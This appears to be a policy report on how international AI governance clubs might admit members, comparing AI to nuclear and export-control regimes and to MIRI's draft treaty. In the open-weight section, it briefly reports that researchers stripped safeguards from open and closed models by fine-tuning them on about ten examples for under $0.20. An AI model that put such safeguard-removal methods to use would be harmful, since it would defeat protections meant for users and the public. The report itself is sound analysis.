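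This reply was stronger in 2024, before Washington loosened its policy on chip sales to China and made deals with the Gulf states. Governments may now expect to get chips bilaterally, without satisfying an international agency.

### The draft superintelligence treaty

MIRI's researchers expect superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. Their proposal, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It would ban members from training any model with more than 10²⁴ calculations and require a new agency's approval for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Members would also restrict research into better training methods and AI chips, which would let developers do more with the same number of calculations.

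Members would have 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into facilities open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000. A single hidden cluster of that size, running at full speed, would take about two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit but would pass the 10²² reporting threshold in about a week.

In return, members could buy AI chips from each other with a presumption of approval, but they would face closer scrutiny when buying chipmaking machines. Notes on the If Anyone Builds It website explain that a country might otherwise join, build a chip industry and then leave. A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and first surrender or disable its large clusters. The NPT has no similar requirement.

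The draft gives the five permanent members of the UN Security Council seats on a 15-member executive council, and other members would elect the remaining ten. A majority could order an inspection, and the host would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. No single government could block an inspection, as it could in a supplier regime. MIRI's later report, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), starts with a council of only the United States and China.

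Non-members could not normally buy AI chips or chipmaking machines. They could still rent monitored chips in member countries, though the website's notes suggest that members might end this too. If any country, member or not, seemed to be working towards superintelligence, members could sabotage its computers or, as a last resort, destroy them by military force.

A single country outside the treaty could defeat its purpose by building superintelligence. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that outsiders would struggle to get enough AI chips, because TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all of them in a couple of plants, and only ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. The team concedes that even a few experts moving abroad could help an outsider, and that better algorithms might eventually make up for a lack of chips.

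The reply is persuasive for most countries but depends on both the United States and China joining. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for this does not exist. The threat of force is also dangerous, because misjudging a data centre could start a war between nuclear-armed states.

### Would the founders face the same limits?

Unlike the NPT, MIRI's draft sets the same limits for every member, including the United States and China. It also counts further training of an existing model as "post-training" and caps it at 10²³ calculations, so the founders could not keep improving their old models with large training runs. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up its lead in AI.

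The treaty's founders could keep using the models they already had, but a later member could not train a new model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. A later member could download these two because their developers published the weights, but the treaty would give it no right to use another member's private models.

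The date the treaty took effect would therefore work partly as a cut-off, and developers might hurry to finish large models before it. Scher and colleagues expect better algorithms to make models trained within the limit more capable by the time an agreement begins, which would narrow the gap between them and those larger models. The restrictions on research would then make it hard for later members to close the rest of the gap.

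The Secure Chips Agreement would hold founders and later members to the same safety standards, but it would not stop anyone from training frontier models. Belfield separately proposes that the United States and its allies train such models jointly, arguing that this would be safer and more legitimate than leaving the work to large companies or rival states. A joint project would also preserve the founders' lead, however. The agreement's main penalty is the loss of access to imported chips, which would threaten a chip supplier less than a country that only buys them. But even the United States depends on factories in Taiwan, so its allies would have some power to enforce the rules against it.

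### A joint project for middle powers

Countries outside the two AI superpowers could also try to build frontier models together. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues that few could afford to build them alone. In October 2025 the United States had computing power equal to about 1,079,000 H100s, while the other six G7 countries together had 79,000. The blueprint projects that the most expensive training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the leading computing cluster will cost more than $20 billion.

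The partners would share these costs and give each other guaranteed access to the resulting models. The blueprint relies on five planned European data centres, each with at least 100,000 AI chips by 2027. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, and the partners would hope to recruit from this group. It includes people who have already moved to those two countries, and the partners would have to persuade many of them to leave well-paid jobs.

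The blueprint describes its intended members as mid-sized economies with substantial AI capabilities and resources. If the founders made this description an entry requirement, it would be a capability test, and a country might build a data centre partly to earn a place. The founders could reduce this incentive by also admitting countries that contribute money, data or researchers.

Sharing costs would not free the partners from American chip suppliers. Abecassis and colleagues therefore argue that the project should concentrate on models first and use computers that its members own and host. They think good models would strengthen the partners' position in later negotiations. They also point to DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, which built models comparable to the best ones for less money. Abecassis and colleagues still expect keeping up to take much more investment than governments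 have planned. The partnership could probably survive a short interruption in chip supplies, but not several years without new chips.

The project would also conflict with MIRI's treaty. A country that joined both could not help train a model above the treaty's limit unless the council approved an exception.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry said WAICO had 38 founding members by 9 November. The list in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* includes Russia, Pakistan, South Africa and Serbia. It also includes Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia,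 three of the five countries that the United States singled out for chip licences that November.

Any state may apply, and the agreement sets no admission criteria (Magliveras 2026). A council of all the members approves applications by consensus if it can, and otherwise by a two-thirds majority of those voting, so one hostile government cannot keep an applicant out. Members pay annual contributions and can leave on a year's notice.

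The agreement takes effect after three ratifications. China's legislature approved it on 6 November, making China the first country to ratify. Magliveras warns that the organisation could begin work with very few members. With only three members, two would be enough to hold a meeting, and one could carry a decision if the other abstained.

WAICO plans to train people, coordinate technical standards, support open-source AI and match countries that need AI with suppliers. Magliveras's account of its functions includes no limits on training AI models and no right to chips or models. The agreement would bind China no more tightly than a member without a frontier developer, but mainly because it imposes few obligations on either.

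Critics doubt that WAICO will treat its members as equals. SESEC asks whether members will adopt Chinese-led standards, and a researcher at the think tank CEIAS considers China's bid to lead AI governance more aspirational than effective so far. China's foreign ministry says WAICO will concentrate on practical cooperation and help for developing countries, but it is too early to tell whether it will. A country that cannot buy American chips gives up little by joining, but membership does not yet guarantee a replacement for them.

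### The open-weight objection

An excluded state can download an open-weight model without joining any agreement. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative pushes people towards models and computers that nobody monitors. Open-weight models are especially important to poorer countries, because running a small model takes much less computing power than training a large one. In a survey that Gomes cites, only 30 countries had public cloud centres with AI chips.

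Some of Gomes's evidence is indirect because it shows people evading restrictions rather than switching to open weights. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using banned AI tools. American companies' move to Chinese models after the June 2026 order against Anthropic fits the argument better, although many of them also saved money.

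Gomes also points out that keeping weights private does not fully protect a model's safeguards. Researchers removed safeguards from both open and closed models by training them further on as few as ten examples. For the closed model, this cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's own service. But the company that runs a closed model can at least shut an abusive customer's account.

Gomes would put controls in the chips that run open-weight models rather than restrict the weights, and an international agency with a role similar to the IAEA's would oversee them. Belfield also wants security features in chips, so the two proposals could partly work together. Neither would do much about small models that run on ordinary computers, and older chips would lack the new features.

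The objection is more serious for the Secure Chips Agreement than for MIRI's treaty. Belfield would more closely regulate training runs above 10²⁶ calculations, 25 times what DeepSeek-R1 needed. Belfield acknowledges that the proposal would be much less compelling if better algorithms greatly reduced the need for chips. MIRI's limit is low enough to stop its members from training and publishing another model on DeepSeek-R1's scale, but the treaty could not recall the copies of DeepSeek-R1 that already exist.

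Abecassis and colleagues warn governments not to rely on open models either. Some licences forbid military use, and governments may stop developers from publishing models that become dangerous enough. The blueprint puts open models three months behind closed ones in one passage and more than six months behind in another. A three-month lag would be a small disadvantage for most civilian uses but could matter in cyber defence.

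### Joining, building or using open models

A middle power with good universities, some data centres and no frontier model can already use open models, so we can set the value of that choice at 0 and measure the others against it. Neither the Secure Chips Agreement nor the draft treaty requires a candidate to build anything, so in the incentive model p, the chance that building leads to admission, is 0.

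Suppose that membership brings benefits worth 7 and obligations that reduce them by 3, so the net benefit (B) is 4. Having its own frontier model is worth 8 more to the country than using open models (V). The cost of building one (K) is 12 outside the agreement and 7 inside, where chips are easier to buy. These numbers are invented, but changing them shows what the decision depends on.

| Assumption | Join without building | Build outside | Join and build |
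|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 4 | −4 | 5 |
| Open models nearly match the best closed ones | −1 | −10 | −6 |
| Open models fall far behind | 5 | 2 | 12 |
| Open models fall far behind, and members cannot rely on chip supplies | 1 | 2 | 3 |

In the second row, good open models reduce both the benefits of membership and V to 2, so the country uses those models. In the third, weak open models raise the benefits to 8 and V to 14. In the last row, V stays at 14, but the benefits fall to 4 and members have the same building cost as outsiders.

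The Secure Chips Agreement allows members to build frontier AI and makes chips cheaper for them, so in the starting case the country joins and then builds. This adds another frontier developer, even though the country did not build to qualify for membership.

MIRI's treaty doesn't allow a country to both join and build. The country joins in the starting case but builds outside the treaty in the last row, unless sanctions or the risk of attack would lower its payoff by more than 1. The treaty would therefore rely most on threats when countries least trusted its founders to keep supplying chips. If the founders refused to admit the country, it would use open models in the first two rows and build in the last two.

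A joint project could also make building outside the agreement better than joining without building. Five equal partners would each pay 2.4 instead of 12. In the starting case, where a country values a model it controls alone at 8, the joint project would be the better choice if the country valued its share of the model at more than 6.4.

The decision also depends on how dangerous the country thinks superintelligence is. A government that shared MIRI's fears would see a race to build it as a threat to its survival. V would be negative, and the treaty would be worth joining even if the country received no chips, provided the government believed that the United States and China would also stop.

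## What the cases have in common and how far they apply to AI

The last column of the table rates the evidence for the entry to its left. "None" with fairly strong evidence means that states probably did not build to gain admission, while "None found" with weak evidence means that the record is too limited to tell whether they did.

| Case | Type of test | Effect on compliance | Main holdouts | Evidence of building to qualify | Strength of that evidence |
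|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | Cut-off date | Probably some restraint | India, Israel, Pakistan | None | Fairly strong |
| IAEA Board seats | Capability | None visible | South Africa, 1977–1995 | None found | Weak |
| Antarctic votes | Capability, later also conduct | Applicants did research to qualify | Canada, Belarus | Stations opened shortly before votes | Fairly strong |
| Seabed claims | Spending by a deadline, plus signature | Unclear | Four consortia | Timing of India's programme | Weak |
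| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Conduct, loose capability | Small gains before entry | India, Pakistan, Israel | None | Fairly strong |
| Enrichment sales | Capability as proposed, conduct as adopted | Little change in exports | South Africa | Almost none | Fairly strong |
| Missile regime | Conduct, plus renunciation for most | Several programmes ended, with other causes | China, Pakistan, Israel | None | Fairly strong |
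| COCOM | Alliance | Serious breaches by members' companies | Neutral producers | None | Strong |
| Wassenaar | Conduct, loose capability | India tightened its lists | China, Taiwan | None found | Moderate |
| 2025 chip tiers | Unclear mix | Untested | India, Poland and others | Talk of domestic chips | Weak |
| Pax Silica | Invitation | No clear effect | Canada, Mexico | None found | Weak |
| Frontier model access | Unpublished | Developers gave officials more access | Foreign governments | None found, some hedging | Weak |

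Antarctica is the only case with fairly strong evidence that states built something to qualify. A research station cost far less than bombs or long-range missiles, and governments knew in advance that one would count. Several of them also had little scientific reason to put another station on a crowded island. In the incentive model, K was low and V was small, so the prospect of a vote could decide whether a state built one. The states that built bombs and long-range missiles had strong enough reasons to do so without membership. Governments designing an AI club should therefore worry most about tests that a state can pass with something cheap that it does not otherwise need.

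### Would members have complied anyway?

CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* reports that only North Korea withdrew from the NPT in 50 years, and that no country made nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. But this record would look much the same if most members had never wanted a bomb and the treaty had changed no country's plans.

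A second article, CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, explains why data alone cannot settle the question. Some countries joined the treaty because they had no interest in nuclear weapons. Others wanted them but joined because of pressure from allies or the offer of civilian technology. In a few, new leaders may have come to regret their predecessors' commitment. All these countries appear in the data as members without a bomb, and all have good reason to say they never wanted one.

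Of 13 earlier statistical studies that CSIS lists, six found less proliferation among NPT members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. The studies disagree partly because few countries have ever sought nuclear weapons, and their programmes were secret. Changing the start date of one or two programmes can change a study's result.

CSIS considers a 2016 study by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu the best attempt so far. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year, then compared members with non-members that had looked similarly likely to join. The estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 1.14% for members and 6.65% for non-members.

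This is good evidence that the treaty restrained some of its members, but the size of the effect is much less certain. Matching can only account for what researchers can measure, and a government that secretly wants a bomb will hide the evidence. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that hidden differences between members and non-members would have to be quite large to reverse their finding. Their estimate also covers the treaty as a whole, including inspections and the threat of sanctions, so it does not show how much of the effect came from the 1967 cut-off date.

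Scholars have had the same argument about economic treaties. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) examined a commitment members of the International Monetary Fund make about their currency policies, and asked whether states comply because they signed or because of the conditions that led them to sign. A reply, *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), disputes von Stein's statistical method and argues that a treaty can both constrain states and screen them.

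The reply's general point applies well to supplier clubs. An exporter needs to know which buyers will keep sensitive goods safe, so a test that sorts states correctly is useful even if it doesn't change how any of them behave. Renunciation tests offer somewhat better evidence that a rule changed behaviour, because a state has to give up something that outsiders can see. But the rule's effect can still be unclear, as with Argentina, which cancelled its missile three years before it joined the missile regime.

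### Admitting members in stages

Founders also must decide how many states to admit at the start. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, use a theoretical model to show why founders might admit states one after another, according to how much cooperation each wants.

In a hypothetical example, five governments are considering a club that sets its rules by consensus. They prefer export controls of strictness 9, 8, 8, 4 and 3 on a ten-point scale, and each refuses to found a club with stricter rules than it prefers. If all five write the rules together, the strictest level they can agree on is 3. If the first three start alone, they can adopt 8. The other two may then join at 8 if they think access to the members' technology is worth the stricter controls, and once inside they cannot lower the standard without the founders' consent.

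The supplier regimes fit this account loosely. Seven close partners founded the missile regime and admitted others on their own terms, whereas Wassenaar included Russia from the start and has weaker rules than COCOM had. But the missile regime and Wassenaar also cover different goods and began in different periods, so the order of admission is only one possible explanation.

Staged admission has a serious drawback for AI if decisions require consensus. A late entrant cannot remove the old controls, but it can block new ones, as Russia has in Wassenaar. This does limited harm when a control list changes slowly, but it would do much more in AI, where members might have to revise the list every few months.

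The states most willing to accept strict AI rules may not be the ones with the most advanced models. MIRI would start with the United States and China because they matter most, while the reasoning of Downs and colleagues supports starting with the most cooperative governments. A club of cooperative governments could agree on strict rules, but few of the companies those rules are meant for might be based in its member states.

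### Bargains, threats and exclusion

A treaty that offers every state the same terms is easy to administer but can require large concessions, because the terms must satisfy the most reluctant state that joins. Separate deals avoid unnecessary concessions, but somebody has to negotiate each one. Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, models the nuclear powers as a single buyer facing this choice. The buyer does best by offering a common treaty to states that would lose little by giving up the bomb, adding private deals for harder cases, and excluding and penalising states that would require too many concessions to win over.

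In Verdier's model, the payment a state needs is based on the danger of facing an armed rival without a bomb, minus the cost of building one and the penalty for staying outside. Suppose the bomb costs 3 and the penalty is 2. Leaving aside the extra cost of deterring cheats, a state that puts the danger at 4 needs no payment, one that puts it at 8 needs 3, and one that puts it at 20 needs 15. If the nuclear powers value each state's restraint at 10, they will pay the second state and exclude the third.

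Verdier tested the argument on how quickly up to 157 countries ratified the NPT. Countries in a long-running military rivalry ratified at a 41% lower rate than similar countries without one. A formal defence guarantee from the United States or the Soviet Union raised the rate by 71%. These results appeared only after Verdier treated members of the Rio Pact, a defence treaty covering the Americas, as an exception, and Verdier could not readily explain why they ratified slowly. The superpowers also gave many of these guarantees for reasons unrelated to the NPT. The data therefore support the broad pattern better than the exact percentages.

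Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) adds an account of who enforces the bargain, based on a game-theoretic model and archival evidence. In this account, most states accepted the NPT because they preferred a world with few nuclear powers. The United States and the Soviet Union coerced the states that still wanted a bomb, which was feasible because there were so few of them. Each superpower also needed the other's cooperation, since restraining only its own allies would put it at a disadvantage. Maddux (2017) introduces reviews of the article by several historians and political scientists in *Article Review Forum 68*.

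One reviewer, Julia Macdonald, asks whether the arrangement can last when the United States bears most of the burden, and whether China would share it. Another, Leopoldo Nuti, doubts Coe and Vaynman's explanation of how the cooperation began. They stress the trouble that France and China caused their superpower allies after acquiring nuclear weapons. Nuti gives more weight to Soviet fears about West Germany and to the Soviet Union's growing ability to strike the United States.

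The disagreement affects what we should expect for AI. If Coe and Vaynman are right, Washington and Beijing might cooperate once other countries' models start causing them trouble, but if Nuti is right, they would first have to feel equally vulnerable to each other. At present the two countries compete for customers, so a state that dislikes American terms can often use a Chinese model.

### Does being close to a bomb bring concessions?

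States would have more reason to build a capability to qualify for a club if they could trade it for favours before it was finished. Verdier's model implies that they can, because a state that can build a bomb cheaply must be offered more to give it up. Verdier also found that larger and richer countries ratified the NPT more slowly, which is consistent with holding out for better terms. But the study used wealth and population as proxies for the ability to afford a bomb, and did not measure enrichment plants or what each state received in return.

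When South Korea announced in the 1970s that it would buy a reprocessing plant from France, the United States threatened to stop supplying fuel and equipment for a reactor under construction, but promised to keep its forces in the country. South Korea lost the plant and got a valuable assurance, though mostly of protection it already had. In 2026, Saudi Arabia obtained a possible route to enrichment without having built an enrichment plant. A government cannot infer from these cases that getting closer to a bomb will reliably earn it a reward.

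### Clubs of allies

Political alignment is a better-documented advantage. *Who Joins the Club?* (Davis 2025) reports an analysis of more than 200 multilateral economic organisations. States were significantly more likely to belong if they were allied with existing members, voted like them at the UN or traded closely with them. Founders often write vague admission rules on purpose, so that they can admit friends quickly and ask more of rivals. According to a comparison reported in Genieser's *Members Only*, these bodies choose members more like golf clubs, which use hidden rules and sponsors, than like soccer teams, which choose by performance.

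India's entry to three supplier regimes and China's failure to enter the same three fit the finding, although these regimes are not economic organisations. The list of countries in the top group of the 2025 chip rule fits it too. But alignment and good conduct can be hard to separate because American allies often copy American export controls, so a club can look biased even when its members apply a conduct test honestly.

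If alignment largely determines admission, p depends little on what a state builds, so states have less incentive to build. They also have less incentive to behave well. Davis warns members not to expect much reform from a candidate that mainly wants status. Members also rarely expel anyone, so a friend they admit may later become a rival and remain a member.

### AI has no equivalent of a nuclear test

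The NPT could divide states by whether they had exploded a device, an event that other governments can usually detect. AI models improve gradually, inside data centres that look ordinary. Any capability test therefore has to set a threshold on a continuous scale, and what that threshold means changes quickly.

Training compute is easier to measure than capability but is a poor substitute for it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that governments have relied on developers' self-reported figures, and that none of the EU, the United States and Britain has set up an independent technical way to check them. A developer might also stay below a compute threshold by training a small model on a larger one's answers, training an existing model further, or splitting the work so that nobody reports the total.

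Ansari also points to the opposite problem in the EU's AI Act, which places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The compute used for leading models has doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are no longer exceptional. At the same time, better methods let powerful models stay below it.

Governments could revise the compute threshold regularly. The AI Act allows this but has no automatic formula, and a club that works by consensus would struggle to agree on each change. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability fivefold each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take only 4 × 10²⁴ after two years, about as many as DeepSeek-R1 took. Two years is a normal delay for changes to the supplier regimes' lists.

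Nuclear weapons also keep their value longer than AI models do. A bomb built to a 1945 design could still destroy a city, but last year's AI model is worth less once rivals have a better one. An AI club could therefore keep more leverage over a recipient than the nuclear suppliers could. Its members would have to renew access every year or so for it to stay valuable, and could stop if the recipient broke its promises. The nuclear suppliers gave India most of what it wanted in 2008 and had much less to offer it afterwards.

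### What chip controls can reach

The strongest argument for applying the nuclear experience to AI is that so few companies make advanced chips or the machines that print them. A small group of governments could therefore limit large new clusters even if most countries did not join.

This advantage may not last long enough for a treaty to use it fully. Ansari reviewed 20 ways to monitor or restrict AI hardware. Power use and heat can already reveal large data centres, but they cannot distinguish AI training from other work such as climate modelling. Software has identified training jobs with 95% accuracy in cooperative data centres, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who try to hide their training. Treaty inspectors would most need mathematical proof of how a developer trained a model and chips that count their own calculations, but these methods are among the least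 developed. Developing these chips would take an estimated 18 months to four years, and they would need about four more years to spread widely enough.

Members would thus wait between five and a half and eight years for reliable counters, while other countries try to build their own chip industries. In Verdier's model, weak monitoring makes cheating more tempting, so founders must offer members more to stay honest or exclude more states. An AI club founded today would face the same choice. Ansari argues that chips only need to reveal tampering, as IAEA seals and inspections are meant to do, not prevent it. That goal is more realistic, but only if members agree beforehand on what happens to a state that gets caught.

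Open weights weaken the comparison further, because chip controls do little to constrain a state that downloads a finished model. The nuclear suppliers never faced a member that gave away working bombs. Chinese developers regularly publish capable models, so a club without China could restrict training more effectively than use.

Private ownership is another difficulty, because admission rules apply to states but companies own most frontier models. When the Canadian developer Cohere bought Germany's Aleph Alpha, anyone applying a capability test would have had to decide which country the German models then counted toward. A company can also move staff or rent computers abroad.

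Private ownership need not prevent inspections. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five security agreements, including the Chemical Weapons Convention. Inspectors under that convention can search for banned production in any member state, and a member cannot refuse a challenge inspection that its executive council launches at another member's request. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme until defectors exposed it. The United States rejected one plan for verifying compliance with that convention because it might reveal companies' secrets. AI companies would probably raise the same objection, since an inspector who can check a training run may also learn how to copy it.

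Five agreements are too few to prove that inspections cause compliance, and states may accept stricter inspections where they have less to hide. But the chemical and biological cases are useful alongside the nuclear one because they involve large civilian industries. They suggest that governments can inspect private companies when they want to, and that disputes over inspections will be about secrecy more than legal ownership.

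### Four admission rules for an AI club

| Rule | Reward for building | States most likely to stay outside | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | High if crossing it brings entry | Poorer states and efficient developers' home countries | States buy computing power to pass the test |
| Fixed founding list | None after the date | Capable latecomers and chip suppliers | Outsiders form a rival group |
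| Conduct test | None | Rivals of the founders | Members favour their allies |
| Renunciation with shared access | None if every state gets the same offer | States that distrust the founders | Members withdraw the promised access |

**A compute threshold** would be the easiest admission rule to state, but also the most likely to lead countries to build models just to qualify. By the arithmetic behind MIRI's draft treaty, 1,600 H100s running at full speed could complete 10²⁶ operations in about two years, and would cost about $50 million. Electricity, buildings and staff would add to this, but the total would be closer to the price of an Antarctic station than of a nuclear weapons programme. A government could qualify with a mediocre model, while a country that trained a better model with less compute would not. The threshold works better as a trigger for safety duties. Developers would then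 have a reason to stay below it, which encourages evasion but does not reward a race.

**A fixed founding list** removes that incentive, as the NPT's cutoff date did, if the founders choose a date that has already passed. If the list covered countries with frontier models at the end of 2026, it might contain only the United States and China. The Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea would have no vote on rules that depend on their factories and machines. A longer list would include them but would still fix a ranking that could soon be out of date. Excluded states would have more alternatives than they had in 1968, including open models and China's new AI organisation. The list would therefore probably fail because outsiders would stop cooperating, even if none built anything to join.

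**A conduct test** is open to countries without a chip industry or a frontier model, and it rewards the behaviour that members want. Its likely weakness is favouritism, because the founders would have to judge whether another government's controls work, and research on clubs suggests they would judge their friends more kindly. Malaysia introduced permits for re-exporting American chips and still faced new restrictions 16 months later. Members could limit the problem by publishing narrow requirements, giving reasons for refusals and letting a state qualify for one item at a time, as the United States did for quantum computers in 2024. They would still need inspections to check whether a good law was being enforced.

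**Renunciation with shared access** would ask states not to train frontier models and would let them use the members' models in return. It could stop new developers without denying their countries the technology. But the June 2026 order against Anthropic showed how quickly Washington can cut off foreign users, including allies, so a promise of permanent access would be hard to believe. Sharing control of the servers or storing copies of the weights abroad would make the promise more credible, but would also make the models harder to protect from theft. Renunciation is also harder to verify than it was for missiles. Argentina could ship its Condor parts to the United States, but a government cannot prove that it has deleted every copy of a model.

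Verdier's logic implies that the founders would save money by making their best offers only to states that might otherwise build a frontier model. Every other government would then have a reason to start a programme so that it could get a better offer for stopping. Offering the same access to every state that renounces building one would cost more, but it would remove this incentive.
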